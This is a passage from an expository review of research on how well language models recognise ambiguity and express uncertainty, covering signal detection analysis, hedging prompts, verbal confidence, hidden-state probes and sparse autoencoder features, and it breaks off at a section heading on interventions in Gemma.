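A high hit rate might mean that a model is good at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, or just that it says "ambiguous" a lot. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates the two. Suppose each question produces some amount of evidence for ambiguity, and the model says "ambiguous" when the evidence passes a cutoff. Ambiguous questions produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, we can estimate two quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

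d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff, and a lower c means the model outputs "ambiguous" more readily.

Suppose a model sees 100 ambiguous and 100 clear questions under three prompts (invented numbers):

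| Prompt | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| "Be careful" | 70 | 31 | 1.02 | −0.01 |
| "List the readings first" | 70 | 10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

With either new prompt, the model correctly flags 70 ambiguous questions. The first prompt only lowers the model's cutoff for calling a question ambiguous, and the increase in false alarms matches what a lower cutoff would produce. The second makes the model better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. Subtracting false alarms from hits would be misleading, because the difference rises from 30 to 39 under the first prompt even though the model is no better at telling the questions apart.

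*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that in experiments on people, changing the payoffs moves the criterion without changing what the participants can perceive. A prompt that encourages caution could work the same way. For numeric confidence, AUROC is the counterpart of d′, since lowering every score by ten points leaves it unchanged.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a case of the first kind. They gave 20 open models multiple-choice questions about pictures, each with a "None of the above" option. Adding an instruction to choose that option when the visual evidence was insufficient raised the average hit rate from 25.7% to 37.4%, but it also more than doubled false alarms, from 5.2% to 11.2%. Average d′ fell from 1.15 to 1.02, and c fell from 1.27 to 0.86. Balanced accuracy still rose by about three points,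 so the prompt would have looked successful if that were the only score reported.

The same calculation on Su and Cardie's published rates gives the following results for six of their models:

| Model | Hits / false alarms, no passages | d′ | Hits / false alarms, passages | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% / 51.8% | 0.65 | 74.8% / 47.5% | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% / 30.4% | 0.63 | 64.0% / 29.6% | 0.89 |
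| GPT-4o | 80.3% / 61.9% | 0.55 | 62.4% / 35.8% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% / 5.9% | 0.53 | 26.8% / 8.9% | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% / 60.5% | 0.12 | 81.4% / 78.8% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% / 68.2% | 0.04 | 56.0% / 39.3% | 0.42 |

GPT-4o correctly labelled more than five times as many ambiguous questions as GPT-4, but the two models were almost equally good at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. GPT-4o applied the label "ambiguous" more readily. Without passages, Qwen2.5-14B labelled 70% of ambiguous questions correctly, but it was close to guessing which questions were ambiguous.

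The passages seem to have helped models recognize ambiguity as well as moving the cutoff. d′ rose for nine of the ten models (all but GPT-3.5 Turbo), though some of the gains are small enough to be noise. Su and Cardie conclude instead that passages mostly act as a cue that a question is answerable and do little to help models reason about ambiguity, which the hit rates alone do suggest. The drop in clarifying questions is more striking given that models got better at judging ambiguity in the other task.

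"Knowing" is too strong a word for these results. Under the bell-curve assumption, GPT-4o's d′ of 0.55 without passages corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. If GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would interrupt 62% of the people who had asked a clear question. Some reluctance to ask is therefore reasonable, but this error rate doesn't justify almost never asking.

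Models also gave different reasons from people for calling a question ambiguous. On questions they had correctly labelled ambiguous, models were more likely than people to say that a name could refer to different people or things. People more often said that the question didn't specify its scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle.

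A model's verdict about ambiguity is an output and doesn't measure the hidden states that produced its ordinary answer. The judging prompt includes a definition of ambiguity and an instruction to look for it, so the model may compute something it never computes when it just answers. In that case, the hidden states behind the ordinary answer would contain no knowledge of the ambiguity for the model to express. Testing this requires probing the hidden states under the answering prompt.

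### Instructions to hedge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts can make a model's wording match its confidence. They used 16 models and 1,000 questions from each of 10 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, they sampled 20 more responses and had a second model check how many were consistent with the claim. The second model also scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. These scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.67.

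A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. If a model flatly states a claim that only 30% of its samples support, the gap is 0.7 and the faithfulness is 0.3. The researchers' overall score, cMFG, averages faithfulness within each of ten equal ranges of confidence and then across the ranges, so that the most common confidence level doesn't dominate.

Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when models were not told to hedge, because they sounded decisive even when their sampled answers disagreed. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised it by up to 0.2, and their exact wording made little consistent difference. The MetaFaith prompts told the model that it was good at sensing its own confidence and gave examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with the MetaFaith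 prompts.

This score can't show whether a model hedged on the right claims. Suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it phrases every claim with a decisiveness of 1, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.5, so its cMFG is 0.5. If it instead gives every claim the same "maybe", with a decisiveness of 0.5, the average gap is 0.25 and its cMFG is 0.75. That is as high as GPT-4o mini's best result, even though this hypothetical model's wording contains no information about any particular claim.

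Some scores are also lower than the formula would normally allow. Even the worst possible wording would give single-claim answers a cMFG of 0.25, but two models scored 0.00 on one dataset without a hedging prompt. Presumably confidence ranges with no answers counted as zero. If so, a prompt could raise the score partly by spreading answers over more ranges.

The prompted models may not have hedged indiscriminately, but an ablation found that much of the gain came from the hedging examples. Without the text about sensing confidence, GPT-4o mini still reached 0.68 to 0.69 on PopQA. Across the four models in this test, the examples alone produced between half and about four-fifths of the improvement. Human raters preferred responses from the full prompts to those from a simple request 83% of the time, but people might well prefer a more cautious tone even when the caution is misplaced.

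Liu and Cohan provide more direct evidence from 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase a model used, they averaged the agreement among its samples. They then measured the spread of these averages across phrases, dividing their standard deviation by their mean. A model that used "probably" when 90% of its samples agreed and "possibly" when 40% did would have a large spread, and a reader could learn something from its choice of phrase. The measured spreads were small, from 0.08 to 0.29.

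Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because they used no hedge when confidence was higher. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It stayed about the same for Qwen3-1.7B, at 0.77 and 0.78.

Liu and Cohan then tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. If it had improved discrimination between phrases, their confidence levels should have moved further apart. They moved closer together in all four:

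| Model | Spread, ordinary prompt | Spread, metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 |

This looks more like a general shift towards caution, although the measure has a weakness. It gives equal weight to every phrase that appears often enough, so a few new near-synonyms could reduce the spread even if the model had become better at deciding whether to hedge. A better test would be to compare the correlation between decisiveness and sampled confidence across individual claims with and without the prompt.

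### Reasoning before rating confidence

Discrimination improves most clearly when a model can reason at length before answering. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 factual and mathematical questions. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" if it was about to end early. The model then gave its answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%.

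On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. The model had become much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all the questions, 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning lowered average confidence in wrong answers to about 80% but left it at about 95% for right answers, so the model had not simply become more cautious about every answer.

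The instructions included "Try not to overestimate your confidence" both with and without reasoning, so this wording can't explain the difference. The math results are harder to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.73, but accuracy also rose, from 27% to 56%, so the two AUROC scores are based on quite different sets of right and wrong answers.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal confidence it can report directly, and has to write out alternatives to estimate its uncertainty. For comparison, they sampled ten short answers, which took about as many tokens in total, and measured their semantic entropy. This had an AUROC of 0.89 on the factual questions. They also had GPT-4o mini read only the reasoning and predict the model's final answer. At the longest reasoning length, GPT-4o mini's uncertainty about its prediction indicated whether the answer was correct almost as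 well as the model's own rating did (0.841 against 0.851).

This is good evidence that the written reasoning contains most of the useful information by the end, but not that the information was absent beforehand. Podolak and Verma didn't probe the hidden states, and the model may have drawn on an internal signal when writing the reasoning. They instructed the model to reason about its confidence, so the reader model could sometimes just pick up a phrase like "I'm pretty confident". The reader also chose from a list of answers that always included the correct one, so its own knowledge could have influenced its choice, even though its instructions were to predict only what the other model would say. The two sets of scores were similarly useful overall, but their rank correlation was just 0.57, so they often differed on individual questions.

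### Putting probabilities into words

When a model's hedges don't match its confidence, it may lack access to that confidence, or it may be bad at choosing words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) isolated the second problem by giving nine models lists of 100 probabilities that supposedly came from another system, such as estimates of flood risk. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

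The score measures whether the order of a model's phrases matched the order of the underlying numbers, with a penalty for unused phrases. It mostly tests discrimination, because a model that always chose "somewhat uncertain" would score zero. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, consistently using one phrase for each probability level, while the other models scored between 0.18 and 0.78. On certainty, no model scored higher than GPT-5.4's 0.37, and all nine used only a few moderate phrases.

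When the prompt stated the most likely value and the sample size behind the prediction, so that models didn't have to work them out, scores stayed the same or fell slightly. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in turning numbers into words.

However, the certainty scores probably exaggerate this difficulty. The researchers measured certainty by the nominal sample size, but estimates near 0 or 1 vary less than estimates near 0.5 with the same sample size. When they used variance instead, which accounts for this, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The predictions were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations that work out at roughly 0.007 to 0.07, so it's hard to see when a sensible model would have chosen "completely uncertain".

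GPT-5.4's likelihood score shows that a strong model can match graded phrases to probabilities when it is given the probabilities. If such a model uses "certainly" for an answer that only half of its samples support, poor understanding of likelihood words is unlikely to be the main reason.

Asking for confidence as a number instead of in words doesn't guarantee a more informative answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which hedged language was often better calibrated than other methods that need only a single response and no access to the model's probabilities. Better calibration doesn't always mean better discrimination, though. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to use each format and found that numbers did only slightly better than words. The numeric version had a cMFG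 of 0.78 to 0.81 on three sets of factual questions, a little above the 0.75 that always saying "maybe" could achieve.

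## What can be read from hidden states

Prompting experiments can show that a model failed to express uncertainty, but not whether it had any to express. Researchers can test for uncertainty more directly by training probes on the model's hidden states. In the 2023 hint experiment, probes distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones even when the model's replies did not. Researchers have since trained similar probes to predict whether a question is ambiguous or whether the model will get it wrong. Most of these probes do better than chance, and some are more than 90% accurate, but it is harder to establish what they are detecting.

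### Training and testing a linear probe

A probe learns from labelled questions. For ambiguity, the labels come from annotators or from the way the researchers wrote the questions. For likely error, the researchers let the model answer each question, mark the answers and use the marks as labels. They then save the model's hidden state h for each question at one layer, either at the last token of the prompt or as an average over all tokens. A linear probe converts h into a probability:

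p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. As an example with invented numbers, suppose h has two entries, 2.0 and −1.0, and a probe for ambiguity has w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1. Then w · h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. The loss for this question is −ln p = 0.31 if it is ambiguous and −ln(1 − p) = 1.31 if it is clear. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, while the language model stays fixed. The researchers then test the probe on questions that weren't used in training, and usually repeat the procedure at many layers.

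Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so a probe can easily fit noise. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, took several precautions against this. The study gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model replied to 42 with a clarifying question, and the study trained a probe to predict which ones from the hidden state just before the reply began. That state has 8,192 entries, so with only 100 examples a probe will fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are random.

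Jalal-Kamali therefore split the requests into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. He penalised large weights and chose the strength of the penalty by splitting the training groups again, so the test requests had no influence on it. He also reran the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. The real probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of request, so 0.5 is chance) peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onwards it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs.

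Shuffling the labels rules out a chance fit, but the probe may still have learned another property that correlates with the label. This is a serious problem for research on ambiguity.

### Probes for ambiguity

In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person might have the telescope. If we replace "telescope" with "binoculars", both readings are still possible, but with "book" only one makes sense. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) made substitutions like these to build 1,529 sentences from 40 originals, and asked four instruction-tuned models of around 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous.

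The models did badly. About half of the 1,097 sentences with this kind of grammatical ambiguity were labelled ambiguous, so answering "yes" every time would score about 50%. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, and the best-scoring model, Gemma, answered "yes" almost every time. The labels may explain some of the errors. The "book" sentence is labelled unambiguous because of what we know about books, although its grammar allows two readings.

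Probes did much better on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. Their accuracy was at least 90% from layer 5 onwards at the last noun and the final punctuation mark. It reached 85–90% at the last token of the prompt, but only from layer 12.

The probes at the first noun and the first verb were 60–70% accurate. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "man" or "saw" can't depend on whether a telescope or a book comes later. The accuracy of these early probes must come from something else, such as an uneven mix of labels or differences in how the variants begin, so it is a better baseline than 50% for the other probes. Every variant also has the same basic structure, which means a probe at the last noun could do well just by recognizing words for optical instruments. The probe results are good evidence that the model encodes the information needed to spot the ambiguity,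 but weak evidence for a general ambiguity signal.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, used a wider range of questions, half from AmbigQA and half from SituatedQA, whose questions depend on a time or place. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens, trained each probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each. At layer 14, accuracy was between 91% and 97% for all three models.

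They also found that the probes relied on very few neurons (single entries of the hidden state). Adding random noise to one neuron in Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, or to three in Llama 3.1 8B, sharply reduced the probe's accuracy. Probes that used only these neurons were nearly as accurate as the full probes, and the same neurons stood out on both datasets. The signal also appeared in very early layers, with accuracy levelling off before layer 5 and Gemma's single-neuron probe passing 90% by layer 2.

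However, the clear questions were the ambiguous ones with details added. "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" The probe may therefore be detecting the extra words, or just the question's length. Averaging over tokens makes length easy to detect because, in many language models, a few entries of the hidden state are very large at the first token, whatever the text. If such an entry is 300 at the first token and near zero elsewhere (invented numbers), its average is about 30 for a ten-token question and 20 for a fifteen-token one.

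If the neurons Zhang and colleagues found are of this kind, that would explain why one to three are enough, why they are the same on both datasets and why the signal appears so early. The researchers tested the few-neuron probes on 1,000 mostly clear questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and the probes labelled 89–98% of them correctly. But trivia questions tend to be long, so a probe for length would probably pass this test too. A better test would use ambiguous and clear questions matched for length.

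### Probes for likely error

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right. They covered 16 datasets, including trivia, science, math and programming, and mostly used base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% on grade-school math to 76% on two sets of factual questions. They compared these figures with a 50% baseline, which is fair only where right and wrong answers are about equally common.

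A probe trained on one dataset often did no better than chance on another, though there was some transfer among the math datasets and among the factual ones. The weight vectors of probes trained on different datasets were nearly at right angles. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several distinct types of uncertainty.

The angles are weak evidence for this, because two probes can point in quite different directions while detecting the same thing. Jalal-Kamali split 100 requests in half and fitted a direction to each half with ridge regression (a linear fit that penalizes large weights). The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, yet each separated the other half's requests very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91. Subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's gave directions that were much more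 stable between halves, with a similarity of 0.82.

The failures to transfer are better evidence, but they too have another explanation. A probe trained on one dataset might learn which topics or question types the model often gets wrong there, which would be little help on other datasets.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence before and after the model answered. It tested five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on factual recall, logic and math questions. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt that asked for a confidence score, the same point from which the model began generating its score. Before answering, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.61 across the three subjects. The best probes' AUROC was higher by 0.05 on math, 0.09 on logic and 0.11 on factual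 recall. After answering, the probes' advantage was 0.07 to 0.15.

A hidden state can also contain clear information about one mistake and almost none about another. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step, for example by using 3 + 3 where the problem called for 3 × 3. A probe identified conversations with a planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. The ordinary instruction-tuned models never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, models almost always gave extreme values, and error rates were similar at the top and bottom of the scale.

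Goel and colleagues used two controls that deserve wider use. They kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data, and AUROC changed by at most 0.003. They also trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, and AUROC stayed above 0.91 even for results that were off by one. Some surface cues may remain, though. The numbers in the problems come from fixed lists, so correct results might tend to be rounder than results with one added. AUROC also rose by about 0.4 between the input and the first layer, which seems early for a model to have checked the arithmetic.

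The same probe had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. This is less surprising than Goel and colleagues' description of it, "knowing but not saying", suggests, because they trained the probe to detect planted errors, not their consequences. They also counted a failure only when the model solved the clean version and then failed the corrupted one, so a problem that the model got wrong both times counts as a non-failure. Accuracy on clean problems was just 23 to 31%, and the published percentages suggest about 86 problems per condition, so each model had at most about 27 possible failures, and probably far fewer. All five results are near chance, so a strong signal seems unlikely, but the data can't rule out a modest one.

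### When the order survives and the scale doesn't

A probe that beats stated confidence might rank answers better, or it might have a better scale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference clearly. It studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further in forecasting. The model reads a question about a future news event and some retrieved articles, reasons about them, and gives a short answer with a probability. The main test had 3,020 forecasts.

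The probe used hidden states from late in the reasoning, at layer 21 of 36. Its input was a summary of how the hidden states' entries varied together across tokens, rather than a single hidden state. The probe and the stated probability ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

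The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above 0.5. Forecasts stated at about 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. As with Channel B in the twenty-question example, the output preserved the ranking and only the scale was wrong.

On another set of questions, based on Al Jazeera articles, the stated probability ranked the forecasts poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.587. The probe was still better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.140 against 0.178 for the stated probability. Whether the model failed to express its uncertainty depends on how well its hidden states rank the same forecasts. If they rank them no better, the information was missing before the model reached its output.

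The stated probabilities of two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, lost some of the ranking as well as the scale. Their AUROCs were 0.669 and 0.691, against 0.768 and 0.783 for probes. Some of the written reasoning already contained the answer or a probability, which might have helped the probe. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the confidence interval included zero.

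A probe's calibration depends partly on the probe. On the same hidden states from Eternis-Forecaster, probes that gave extra weight to certain tokens ranked forecasts about as well as the covariance probe but were persistently overconfident. A low ECE therefore shows only that someone can compute a well-calibrated probability from the model's hidden states using labeled examples, not that the model contains one.

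Most of the ranking information was present before the model began to reason, since probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test). By contrast, Podolak and Verma found that a little reasoning made stated confidence much more informative on factual questions. Perhaps the retrieved articles explain the difference, because a forecasting model can detect before reasoning whether they point to an answer, whereas a model working from memory may need to write out candidate answers.

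Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles one at a time and measured how the forecast changed. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. A model's stated probability can therefore reflect evidence that its written reasoning leaves out.

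### Which layers carry the signal

The studies are fairly consistent about where in the network the signals appear:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ambiguous question | Levels off before layer 5 |
| Karamolegkou and colleagues | Ambiguous sentence | From layer 5 at the last noun, from layer 12 at the end of the prompt |
| Goel and colleagues | Planted error in an earlier step | 39% to 64% of the way through |
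| Cohen and colleagues | Wrong answer | Half to three-quarters of the way through |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Wrong forecast | Layers 19–24 of 36 |
| Kale | Wrong answer | Around layers 16–24 |
| Jalal-Kamali | Clarifying question instead of an answer | Layers 36–76 of 80 |

Signals about wording appear in early layers, as expected, and signals about the model's own performance are strongest around the middle layers or a little later. By then, earlier layers could already have retrieved facts and compared candidates. Kale's range is only approximate because Kale tested every eighth layer and averaged over models of different depths. Layer 24 is three-quarters of the way through Llama 3.1 8B but less than halfway through Qwen3-32B.

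Some probes get worse in the last layers. Cohen and colleagues found that precision dropped markedly there, so a larger share of the answers that the probe flagged as wrong were right. Kale found that calibration often deteriorated too. One plausible reason is that the last layers rearrange the hidden state to pick the next word, which leaves the information about likely error in a form that a linear probe can't easily use. But Jalal-Kamali's probe held up through layer 76 of 80, and the 2023 answerability probes did well at the last layer.

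A signal can be decodable at the middle layers without changing how the model processes the question. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with the Tuned Lens, which is trained to convert the hidden state at any layer into output probabilities. These show roughly which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. They applied the lens to five models on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and compared the questions the models got right with those they got wrong.

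The probability of the eventual answer jumped suddenly, at about the same layers for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers settled slightly later, as expected if models need more layers for harder questions, but the effect was weak. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and task, but exceeded 0.3 in only 27. After the jump, wrong answers had consistently lower probabilities than right ones, so the output probabilities reflected some uncertainty, even though the timing of the jump revealed little of it.

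### What else a probe could be reading

Probes have an advantage over the model's own reports because they learn from labels. Each GLM probe, for example, trained on 11,835 labelled forecasts, while the model had to give a probability with no feedback on its past forecasts. Some of the gap between the probes and the model's reports is therefore due to feedback.

A simple way to improve the calibration of stated confidence is to adjust it using labels, which probes also learn from. Sarfati and colleagues did this on competition math with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. They used isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. The adjusted scores had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

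Ranking is harder to equalize, because a probe also learns from the labels which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. If a model is poor at sports trivia, for example, a probe could achieve a decent AUROC by giving every sports question a low score, even if nothing in the hidden states distinguished the model's guesses about sports from the facts it knew.

A broader worry is that a probe may detect features of the prompt rather than the model's own state. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when a retrieved article contained the answer, and 26–33% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore rank forecasts quite well just by detecting whether the articles contained the answer. That information is useful for judging uncertainty, but any competent reader could get it from the articles.

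Jalal-Kamali measured this effect by training an identical probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model that had not produced the responses, and using it to predict when the 70B model would ask for clarification. The small model's probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, against 0.866 for the 70B model's own probe, which suggests that at least some of the signal is not specific to the large model.

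A small model given the same prompts captured about 60% of the large model's apparent signal, measured from the chance level of 0.5, because some requests were vaguer than others. The remaining 0.14 or so could be private information about what the large model was going to do, but as Jalal-Kamali notes, part of it may come from the larger model extracting more detail from the prompts. A control model of similar size would help separate these two explanations.

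*Masked by Consensus* (2026) sets out the same test for correctness. It treats a hidden state as a combination of public features of the question, such as its subject, and private ones, such as whether the model retrieved a fact from memory. If a probe predicts a model's mistakes as well from another model's hidden states as from the model's own, there is no evidence of private knowledge. Two models often fail on the same questions, which complicates the test because one model's private features can then predict the other's errors. The most informative questions are therefore those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

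Once a model has written its answer, the text of the answer can also help predict whether it is wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a baseline using only ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes of hidden states. The study also warns that rough automatic marking can create a spurious signal that persists even when a probe is transferred to new data. For example, a marking rule that demands an exact match might fail long answers more often. A probe that had learned to detect length would then appear to predict errors on every dataset marked that way.

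### How much information stays hidden

If a model contains information that its outputs lack, a probe should rank answers better than the best score available from the outputs. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, made this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their result is in the first row of this table, and the others come from Sarfati and colleagues:

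| Model | Task | Probe AUROC | Output score | Output AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice exam | 0.787 | Entropy of the four options | 0.805 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Forecasting | 0.756 | Stated probability | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasting | 0.768 | Stated probability | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasting | 0.783 | Stated probability | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B | Competition math | 0.894 | Output probability of the response | 0.752 |
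| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration | Competition math | 0.929 | Output probability of the response | 0.865 |

The probe has no advantage in the first two rows and a clear one in the other four, though its advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash shrank when the researchers removed the cases of leakage. The gap varies too much to support a general claim that models' hidden states contain more information than their outputs express. The first row also understates what the hidden states contain, because its probe used only three features. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives its conclusion, *Mostly Not*, in its full title.

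The three features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers use these because single features are often easier to interpret than raw neurons. Patel and colleagues sorted the model's answers by whether they were right and whether the model was confident, with confidence measured by the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They then looked for three kinds of feature:

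- Uncertainty features were more active on unsure right answers than on confident right ones.
- Error features were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones.
- Mixed features passed both tests.

Switching off a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Most of the error features had almost no effect when removed. Removing 55 mixed features together raised accuracy slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%, and lowered average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Removing random features as a control hardly changed either figure.

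Patel and colleagues call the mixed features detrimental because removing them improved accuracy. But accuracy barely rose, while the entropy of the model's output probabilities fell sharply. The features seem to carry uncertainty into those probabilities, so the model uses the signal here. That makes them useful to anyone who wants a model's outputs to express its uncertainty. The fall in entropy is partly a result of selection, since the researchers had kept only features whose removal lowered entropy without hurting accuracy, but it persisted on held-out questions.

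The error features may contain very little knowledge, which is a simpler explanation than the model having knowledge it doesn't use. A classifier that used them to predict mistakes performed near chance. Only 7.5% of Llama's error features kept that label when the researchers changed the cutoff for confidence. They also tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so many of the 255 error features could be flukes.

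Examining features one at a time may also miss a signal that is spread across many of them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined 24,576 autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, an early model much weaker than current ones. No single feature explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained at least 35%.

Still, confident mistakes are plausibly hard to detect, since a model may retrieve a learned falsehood in the same way as a true fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a similar conclusion in its full title, that internal states "Mainly Reflect Knowledge Recall Rather Than Truthfulness". If so, a probe for likely error would catch guesses much more easily than learned falsehoods.

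A probe finds little when the model has barely computed the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gave a model the path of an ant on a grid and a proposed final position, which might be wrong. The wrong positions were correct endpoints for other paths, so nobody could tell from the position alone whether it was correct. On short paths, a probe for whether the position was correct scored 0.70, against 0.59 for a score from the model's output. On paths too long for the model to track without writing out its working, it had barely computed the answer, and the two scored 0.58 and 0.54.

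## How a model computes the confidence it states

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses its internal signals when a user asks how sure it is. Probes alone can't show this, so they altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and measured how its stated confidence changed.

Researchers have compared two hypotheses about how a model computes the confidence it states. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when asked for it. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes its confidence while answering, stores the result in its hidden states, and retrieves it if asked. If cached retrieval is correct, a confidence signal exists even when nobody requests a rating.

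### The prompt, token by token

Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten grades of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each grade stands for a range of probabilities, and they used the midpoint, so "Almost certain" counts as 0.95. One TriviaQA question asks for the name of a hare's nest, which is a form. The positions that matter come in this order:

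| Position | Role |
|---|---|
| Answer colon | The colon before the answer, where a model predicts the answer's first word |
| Last answer token | The end of the answer, here "form" |
| Newline | The first token after the answer |
| Token after the newline | A control |
| Instructions | More than a hundred tokens that ask for a rating and list the grades |
| Confidence colon | The end of the prompt, where the model predicts the grade |

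Information moves between positions through attention, the part of each layer that lets a token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens but not later ones. At the newline, the model has therefore processed the whole answer but not the request for a rating, so a confidence signal there can't be a response to the request. However, the prompt begins with a statement that the model will see an answer it gave before, which might suggest that some kind of judgement is coming.

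### Five interventions on Gemma

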